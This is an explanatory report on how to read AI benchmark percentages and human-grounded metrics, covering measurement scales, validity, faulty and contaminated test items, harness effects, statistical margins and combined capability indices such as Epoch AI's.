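# Interpreting AI benchmark scores and human-grounded metrics

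## What benchmark scores and human-grounded metrics are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers. Developers run new models on many benchmarks and publish the results, mostly as percentages. A human-grounded metric is a measurement in a unit that has meaning outside the test, such as the hours a skilled person would need for the same work, or the number of harmful replies in a million conversations. Product announcements and safety reports include both kinds of number, often side by side, and readers can easily confuse them.

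Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software after training on enormous amounts of writing. People can't tell how good such a program is at mathematics by inspecting it, so they test it. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Users care less about the score on any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether the system can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes or teach their children.

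### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark result depends on the items (the questions or tasks), the harness, the scorer and the summary rule. The harness is the setup in which the model takes the test, including the prompts, tools, software, and limits on time and length. The scorer turns each answer into a mark, and the summary rule turns the marks into one number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon". Its example is GSM8K, an older set of school arithmetic problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

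An invented item of that type might read, "A theatre sells three rows of 14 seats at £9 a seat, then refunds five of the seats. How much money does it keep?" The answer key lists 333. The harness adds instructions to the question (work step by step, put the final number on the last line), allows one attempt and no calculator, and caps the length of the reply. The model writes out its working and ends with "£333". An extraction program takes the last line, removes the pound sign and passes "333" to the scorer, which matches it to the key and records a 1.

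If the extraction program had left the pound sign in place, the same correct reasoning would have received a 0. A model that leaves out the refund and outputs 378 also gets a 0, so the two cases look the same in the list of marks.

Suppose the benchmark has 500 such items. The score is usually the mean of the marks, (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀₀) / 500, where each x is 0 or 1. A model with 410 ones scores 82%. A benchmark's designers might instead weight hard items more heavily, or give the point only if the model succeeds on several attempts in a row.

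Exact matching works for arithmetic but not for essays. For code, the scorer is often a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. A human rater or a second language model may judge open-ended answers. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes programmatic scorers as objective but brittle, while model judges catch nuance but introduce some randomness and possibly bias.

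The harness matters more when the model is an agent, which acts in many steps and uses tools. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, lists three extra concerns for such tests: the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffolding (the software that lets the model act) and the configuration of the sandbox (the sealed-off computer it acts in). So a score describes the model and harness together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

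Benchmark suites come in two broad types. Capability suites measure what a system can do. A current example is FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A model earns a point for each correct final answer. Safety suites measure how a system behaves when someone asks for, or tries to extract, something it should not provide. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots with prompts in twelve hazard categories, and an automated evaluator marks whether each reply is a violation.

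(A test of hacking skill is a capability test even when a safety team runs it, since a high score means that the system can hack.)

The right answer is harder to agree on in a safety suite than in arithmetic. Everyone agrees that the theatre keeps £333, but two sensible people may disagree about whether a frank answer on drug doses does harm. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a target whose definition is contested.

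### "Better", "ten points better", "twice as good"

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and never agreed. The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought the members were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, each with a scale that supports some claims and not others. The scales differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

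| Scale | Harmless change to the numbers | Strongest claim it permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any function that keeps the order | "better" | hardness of minerals, places on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | "ten points better", where every point is the same amount | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | "twice as good" | length, duration, energy use |

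(Stevens also had a nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts.)

The table is based on a test from *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), a paper on measuring search engines. A statement is meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every legitimate change of scale. For example, "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C" fails the test because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. "The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C" remains true in Fahrenheit, where both steps are 18 degrees.

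How to interpret a benchmark percentage depends on what one takes it to measure. As a count of solved items, it is straightforward. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, grants that 20% is double 10%, because the model with the higher score solved twice as many items. If a new version moves from 82% to 91%, "an 11% improvement" and "half as many errors" are both accurate descriptions of its results on those items.

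The same percentage is a much weaker measure of ability, because the gaps between models' scores depend on which items the benchmark's designer chose. In a made-up example, a model called Ash solves only easy items, Birch solves easy and medium ones, and Cedar solves easy, medium and hard ones. On a benchmark with 40 easy items, 10 medium, 30 hard and 20 that none of them can solve, they score 40%, 50% and 80%. On a second benchmark with 40 easy items, 30 medium, 10 hard and the same 20 impossible ones, the same models score 40%, 70% and 80%. Their order stays the same, but the larger gap is between Birch and Cedar on the first benchmark and between Ash and Birch on the second.

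This is why Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, distrusts the common practice of plotting scores over time and then looking for speed-ups or extending the line. On this view, arithmetic on scores without natural units produces nothing meaningful. Stevens was less strict. He conceded that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data and often learned something from it, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. For benchmarks, usually nobody knows how unequal the steps are.

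Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that one system may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, in which case there may be no single scale on which to rank them. A higher total score then shows only that a system did better overall on that particular mix of items.

One proposed solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. Perrier gives a score from such a model as a hypothetical example of an interval scale, on which equal steps in score represent equal differences in ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the objection that any rescaling of the ability scores that preserves their order produces an equally valid model. If so, the equal steps come from the statistician's choice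 of formula.

### Validity, reliability and prediction

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or behaviour that people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set it out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for traits that nobody can observe directly. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweaty palms, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Further experiments can distinguish the two explanations, since they predict different results when, for example, the threat is to the student's money.

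The same reasoning applies to the theatre problem. A high score on 500 similar problems might reflect mathematical reasoning, or it might reflect familiarity with this style of question, perhaps even with these exact questions. Changing the names and numbers should make little difference to the score if it reflects reasoning, but could make a large difference if it reflects familiarity.

Reliability is a separate and more modest requirement. Repeating a test on an unchanged system should give about the same result. A model that has memorised the answer key will score 95% every time, so its score is reliable even though it measures memory. Perrier notes that AI adds a complication, because the system itself may change between two runs in ways the tester cannot see.

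"Reliability" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by researchers on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the agency's definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure". The "item" there is a product, not a test question, so a reliable test can show that a product is unreliable.

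Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts some later outcome. The test doesn't have to resemble the outcome. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a company might find that mathematics scores predict how well chatbots handle customer complaints, because larger models tend to do better at both. The scores would be useful to the company even though the mathematics benchmark doesn't measure tact.

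Predictive validity is also always specific to a particular outcome and particular conditions. A score that predicts success at fixing small bugs may be useless for predicting success at designing a new program. One of the open research questions NIST lists is how well evaluations before release predict a system's functionality, risk and impacts afterwards.

### Human-grounded metrics

One response to all this is to measure in units that people already understand. Human-grounded metrics, in the sense used here, fall into four families:

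- **Human working time.** How long do people need for the tasks that a system can complete? The best-known version is the time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that an AI is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.
- **Comparison with human work.** How often does an expert accept the system's output, or prefer it to a professional's?
- **Uplift.** How much more, or how much faster, do people achieve with the system than without it, or than with another one?
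- **Incidence in real use.** How often does a behaviour occur per unit of actual use, such as harmful replies per million conversations?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses "human-grounded" more narrowly, for studies that test whether people can understand how a model works by having them do simplified tasks.

This report uses an invented model, Larch, as an example throughout. Larch scores 82% on a coding benchmark and refuses 97% of the requests in a safety suite. Its 50% time horizon is four hours. Experts accept 45 out of 100 of its reports. Programmers who use it work 1.5 times faster, and its users receive 12 harmful replies per million conversations.

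The 82% means Larch solved 410 of 500 particular items in one harness. It doesn't measure how long those items would take a person or whether anyone would pay to have them solved.

The four-hour horizon means that Larch should succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people about four hours. Larch itself may finish or fail such a task in ten minutes. The horizon doesn't show that Larch can do every four-hour job, because about half of its attempts fail and the estimate comes from a particular set of tasks.

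The "1.5 times faster" figure describes programmers working with Larch, not Larch alone. A job that used to take an hour now takes 40 minutes. This is compatible with a four-hour horizon because people still have to explain the job to the model, read its output and fix it, and they spend part of the day on work that doesn't involve the model. A different firm using the same model might see no gain, or a loss.

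The two safety numbers differ in a similar way. The 97% refusal rate comes from prompts that test designers wrote to provoke harm, and real users send a very different mixture. The rate of 12 harmful replies per million conversations comes from real use. If Larch handles 50 million conversations a week, that is about 600 harmful replies a week, which nobody could work out from the refusal rate.

Several of these units are also measured on better scales than ability scores are. Stevens used the example of time, where one period can properly be called double another, so four hours of human work is literally twice as much as two.

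But a meaningful unit does not by itself make a measurement valid, as another example from Cronbach and Meehl shows. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the time since it last ate, which gives an exact number in a familiar unit with a true zero. But if "hunger" means the body's need for food, the number leaves out how much energy the animal has spent since eating. Two rats that ate six hours ago get the same reading, even if one has been running in a wheel since then.

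Larch's numbers are open to the same kind of doubt. Lewis notes that a "two-hour task" might have been a one-hour or a four-hour task if the people timed on it had been more or less able, and argues that a doubling of a model's horizon does not by itself mean the model is twice as capable. The count of 45 accepted reports depends on which experts reviewed them. The rate of 12 harmful replies per million includes only those that a person or program detected, so if two out of every three were missed, the true rate would be 36 per million.

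## How test results become a percentage

Larch, the invented model from the previous section, solved 410 of 500 coding items, so its developer reports 82%. Every step before the final division involved a choice. Somebody picked the items, wrote the tests that mark the answers, decided how long Larch could work and how many attempts it had, and chose a way to average. Another team could make equally sensible choices and report a quite different number for the same model.

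### Which items go in

The best data on how designers make these choices come from Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to screen out irrelevant papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the counts are approximate.

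About 12% of the benchmarks used easily available data for all their items, and another 27% did so for some. Only 17% used random sampling for any part of the test, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Convenient items can have unintended quirks. For example, AIME, a popular source, is a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a score on such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

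In a review of papers that introduce benchmarks, 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review stops at 2024 and does not cover the scores that companies publish at product launches, but it fairly represents the benchmarks that many of those scores come from.

### Faulty items and leaked answers

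From August 2024, developers widely used SWE-bench Verified to measure how well models write software. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a real issue in an open-source project. The model is given the issue's description and the project's code, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests. Three experts had checked every task for fairness, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

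The first problem is bad tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

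The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so the audit found about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still enough to make comparisons between top models unreliable. If no ordinary correct solution could pass those 82 tasks, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The second reason is contamination, which means that test material had got into the models' training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce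 the original fix or specific details of the problem text word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID number. This can happen without any developer cheating, because the projects are public and many companies train on them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. By then the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could score above about 70%, so models must be passing some of them. This is probably partly because some tests are not thorough enough and accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers put 9.4% of the benchmark in that group.

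Faults can therefore raise or lower a score, and they don't affect every model equally. Researchers at Stanford (2025) call such faults "fantastic bugs" and warn that they can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

Faulty questions also matter more as scores rise. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, contain errors. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) puts the highest score possible without cheating at about 93%. When GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, faulty questions could account for only a small part of the 56 points it missed. When GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, they could account for about two thirds of what it missed. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so MMLU is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them.

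(Outside audits are becoming more common. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.)

### Harness, budget and repeated runs

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9%. Both scores could be correct. A buyer who plans to use the model without special software should probably give more weight to the first, while someone who wants to know what the model can do at its best should look at the second.

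Smaller choices also affect scores. The Decoder describes an Epoch AI analysis in which one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The testing libraries used different prompt wording and different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 points. According to OpenAI's audit, the record score rose 6 points over six months, so changing the scaffold can affect a score more than half a year of progress.

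Spending more money can also raise a score. In October 2026 the mathematics project First Proof (2026) gave several AI systems ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888.

Two runs of the same model on the same items rarely get exactly the same items right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems, one in the ordinary web app and one in Epoch's own harness. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight different problems across the two, so it solved only four both times.

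Those eight give a "pass@2" of 17%. Pass@k is the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it never falls as k grows. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each item and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 94%, but it solves only 6% of items on all four attempts. Pass@4 is useful for someone who can easily check answers and discard the failures, while someone who has to trust every answer needs a figure closer to the 6%.

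### Scoring and averaging

Exact matching was the most common scoring method in Bean and colleagues' review. About 81% of the benchmarks used it for at least part of their scoring, and 17% used a language model as a judge. Judges disagree, and switching judges can change the models' scores and ranking. Unit tests also miss some problems, and project maintainers reject some code that passes them.

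The percentage also depends on how the benchmark scores wrong answers. FrontierMath gives no points for a wrong or missing answer, so guessing can't lower a score. First Proof introduced negative marks in its October round to encourage systems to give no answer when they don't have a good one. A model that always guesses would look better under FrontierMath's rule.

The developer then averages the results, and the score depends on the method. Suppose a coding benchmark has 200 items in Python, 80 in JavaScript and 20 in Rust, and a model solves 80%, 70% and 20% of them. Averaging over items gives 220 out of 300, or 73%. Averaging the three languages equally gives 57%. Both methods are common, and a reader who sees only a score of 57% can't tell which one the developer used.

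### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark is a sample from a much larger set of questions that its designers might have asked. If the items are independent draws from that larger set, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of items solved and n is the number of items. For a score of 70% on 300 items, p(1 − p) is 0.21. Dividing by 300 gives 0.0007, and the square root of that is 0.026, or 2.6 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 70% plus or minus 5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Larch's 82% on 500 items has a margin of about 3.4 points.

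(A statement about those 300 items alone has no such error. The interval matters as soon as somebody treats the score as evidence about mathematics or coding in general, which is nearly always.)

Published charts often show error bars narrower than a 95% interval. On the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark (2026), the error bars extend one standard error each way, so a reader has to roughly double them to get a 95% interval.

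Related items make the true margin wider than the formula suggests. Imagine that the 300 items are really 60 passages with five questions each. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to miss several of its questions, so the fifth question adds less information than the first. In the variance of the average, each item now brings a covariance with its four neighbours as well as its own variance. With groups of size m and a correlation of ρ between items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

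1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 300 items carry as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to 9. Real benchmarks contain groups like this. Three of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős propose different values for the same unknown number, so a proof of any one would settle all three.

Comparing two models on the same items has the opposite effect, because both models tend to find the same items hard. Say that model A solves 222 of 300 items (74%) and model B solves 210 (70%). If they had taken separate tests of 300 items each, the 4-point gap would have a margin of about 7 points and could easily be luck. On a shared test, the items that both models solve, or both miss, cancel out. What remains is b, the number of items that only A solves, and c, the number that only B solves:

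SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If A alone solves 20 items and B alone solves 8, the gap is 4 points and the margin of error is 3.4, just small enough to rule out zero. If the counts are 62 and 50, the gap is still 4 points, but the margin is nearly 7, almost as large as it would be without pairing. The headline scores are the same in both cases, so others can make the paired comparison only if developers publish item-level results.

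### Points without units

Even if scores were perfectly precise, the gaps between them would still depend on the mix of items, as they did for Ash, Birch and Cedar. This also distorts charts of progress. On a benchmark with 300 items, a new model might solve everything the old one did plus all the medium items. If 100 of the items are medium, the score rises by 33 points. If 20 are medium, it rises by 7. The model's advance is the same in both cases, but a chart of the first benchmark would show a breakthrough, while a chart of the second would suggest that progress had slowed.

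Lizka objects to the Y-axis because most benchmarks are grab-bags of this kind. Nobody chose the number of medium items to match how much those items matter. In Lizka's example, a sudden 20-point jump on FrontierMath might mean that a new training method had improved mathematical ability in general, or that the model had learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. The percentage doesn't show which happened, so someone has to look at which problems the model newly solved.

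Lewis's version of the argument has two steps. A score is evidence of how well a model answers questions of some type, and how well it answers them is evidence of the ability people care about. Loose correlations at both steps are enough to support "A is probably better than B", but "the gap has doubled" requires both relationships to be almost exact. Lewis adds that the last few points may be worth nearly everything or nearly nothing. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time is useless, so almost all the value lies in the remaining 1%, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough in one attempt out of a hundred would already be transformative.

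Schools mostly respect this limit with human exams. They use marks to decide who passes and to rank pupils, and few people would conclude that a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

If a company draws benchmark items at random from its own customer requests, the mix of items is no longer arbitrary. When 7% of the requests are of medium difficulty, a model that learns to handle them gains 7 points, which is the right size because it can now handle another 7% of the requests. The score then measures the share of the workload the model can handle, but only for that company. Few benchmarks use any random sampling, so most published percentages can't be read this way.

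### When the order fails too

Critics of how benchmark scores are calculated usually accept that the scores can still rank models. This is safe to assume when the better model solves every item the weaker one solves and others too, because no change in the mix of items can then reverse their order.

Often, though, each of two models solves some problems the other misses, so their ranking can depend on the mix of problems in the test. Suppose one model solves 40% of standard problems and 20% of hard ones, while another solves 60% and 5%. On a test with 100 of each, the second leads by 65 to 60. With 100 standard problems and 200 hard ones, the first leads by 80 to 70. The figures come from Lizka, who saw roughly this pattern between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath. Rankings can also differ between broader categories. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but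 not on software engineering*, puts Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering, on indices that combine several benchmarks.

The order of models' scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, but faulty items, contamination or a favourable harness can each reverse that order, and so can luck when the gap is small. A ranking deserves much confidence only when the lead is wide and holds across different sets of items, with the models tested in the same harness.

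### What percentages are still good for

Milestones don't need units. "No model had ever solved this problem, and now one has" is informative however the designers weighted the problem.

Benchmark scores are also a sound way to measure lags between models. If one group of developers reaches a score in January and another reaches it in May, the second is four months behind on that test. Rescaling the scores wouldn't change the lag, because both groups would still reach the equivalent score on the same dates. First Proof cites Epoch's May 2026 estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. The gap in research mathematics looked much wider. In October 2026, First Proof's reviewers judged a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which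 puts the Kimi K3 system at least ten months behind. Lags stop being informative once a test is saturated, because all the groups have caught up with each other on it.

Percentages also work well for regression testing, where a team runs the same items in the same harness before and after each change to its system. If an update to Larch fixes 25 items and breaks 25 others, the score stays at 82%, but the useful output is the list of 25 new failures. For this purpose, the benchmark only has to include things the team doesn't want to break, whether or not it measures coding ability in general.

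### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with problems that can take a specialist days. When it was new, in July 2025, the best scores were around 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for the leader, OpenAI's o4-mini. 量子位 (QbitAI), a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

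The 6.3% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 48 private problems, so 6.3% was 3 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the final share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 private ones. Astra solved 40 of those 41, or 97.6%.

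The repairs can't explain the rise, though. Even if all 19 faulty problems were among the original 48 and o4-mini's three successes were all on sound ones, it would have solved 3 of 29 sound problems, or about 10%. A rise from 10% to 40 out of 41 in fourteen months is still a large advance.

Another concern is that OpenAI's models may have an unfair advantage on FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has some of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked for this with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it didn't have. Leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had, and Epoch found that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

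Even a score of 97.6% is uncertain. The simple standard error fails this close to the maximum because it gives an interval that extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from about 87% to 99.6%. Also, a later, much stronger model could solve at most one more problem.

The score also does not measure success at open research questions, because every Tier 4 problem has a known answer that a program can check. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important problems, posed or studied by Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved two of them, or 3%, and that four other leading models solved none.

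The 3% comes from a test in which each model had one attempt per problem and $300 to spend, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Writing in Lean can add an enormous amount of work. One AI-generated proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more of the 68 problems, each at a cost of more than $300. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

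## How many benchmarks are combined into one index

A developer may have a dozen benchmark percentages for one model, and the obvious summary is their average. The table shows two models' scores on three benchmarks.

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Third benchmark | Plain average | Average with the first counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 67.5 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 55 | 61.7 | 63.75 |

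B wins on the plain average and A wins if the first benchmark counts double, although none of the scores has changed.

Weights determine how much a point on one benchmark counts relative to a point on another. In the plain average, points on every benchmark count equally. A leads by 20 points on the first benchmark and trails by 10 and 15 on the others, so it loses by 5 in total. Doubling the first benchmark's weight turns A's 20-point lead into 40, so it wins by 15 in total. Someone who mainly cares about what the first benchmark measures could reasonably prefer that weighting.

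An equally weighted average depends on what counts as one benchmark. Suppose the first benchmark covers algebra and geometry, and its designers publish the two halves separately. If each model scores the same on both halves, the last column of the table gives the plain average of the four resulting benchmarks, and A is now ahead.

In an equally weighted average, benchmarks with a wider spread of scores have more influence. Leading models are within five points of each other on MMLU, so in an average of ten benchmarks, MMLU can separate two of them by at most half a point. A test on which they range from 10% to 80% can separate them by up to seven points. Rescaling every benchmark to the same spread would even out their influence, but it would also magnify small gaps on MMLU that may come from its faulty questions.

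An index can also ignore the scores and use only the order of the models on each benchmark, but a majority vote of the benchmarks may then produce no winner. Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C on one benchmark, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is general. Suppose a rule turns any set of rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking, puts one model above another whenever every benchmark does, and never lets the order of two models depend on how any other model did. Arrow's theorem shows that such a rule must copy one benchmark's ranking and ignore the rest.

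Averages also have a more practical problem: models are not all tested on the same benchmarks. An old model may have results on five easy benchmarks and a new one on five hard ones, so the old model could easily have the higher average.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI uses a revised form of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The formula comes from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

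expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as C rises above D and zero as C falls below it. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's items vary in difficulty. α is large when the items are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from solving few of them to solving most.

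The formula also works in reverse. If p is the score, then

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Larch, the invented model, scored 82% on its coding benchmark, so the logarithm is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.52. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.1, Larch's capability is 1.52/0.1, or about 15 points, above the benchmark's difficulty.

The same arithmetic lets us compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model, Alder, scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new one, Willow, scores 50% on a hard benchmark. A third model, Maple, scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, Maple is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 22 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 44 points harder than the easy one, and Willow is 44 points more capable than Alder.

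This example assumes that the slopes are known, but the real method has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Their program starts from rough guesses and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power that went into each model, so a steady rise in estimated capability over time comes from the benchmark scores.

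In 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of its index, which produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of one best fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. As top models approach 100% on more benchmarks, Epoch could need harder tests before it can include them.

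When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the scores give little information about how far the benchmark is beyond the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

Adding 7 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so no predicted score changes. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 also leaves every predicted score the same. The data therefore can't determine where zero is on the scale or how large one point is, so whoever builds the index has to choose both.

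Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit of the original scale equals about 24 ECI points. Those two models have no error bars because their scores are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

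Ratios of ECI values are meaningless, as are ratios of Celsius temperatures, so GPT-5 isn't "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gaps between values can be compared if you accept the formula. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 162, and its lead over GPT-5 is a little over half of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Scores can also change after a model's release because Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an early version with 39 benchmarks and 147 in September 2026. It is therefore best to compare ECI values from the same version.

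### What a ten-point gap predicts

A ten-point gap between two models on the index corresponds to a larger difference in expected score on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, has a shallow slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steeper slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML, and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, the same two models should score 25% and 72%.

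Further up the scale, the same ten-point gap changes the expected score less on these two tests. Between 160 and 170, the formula gives a rise from 76% to 88% on WeirdML and from 96% to 99% on ARC-AGI. But on each benchmark, ten points always multiply the odds, the ratio of expected successes to failures, by the same factor. That factor is e^(10α), or about 2.2 for WeirdML and about 8 for ARC-AGI.

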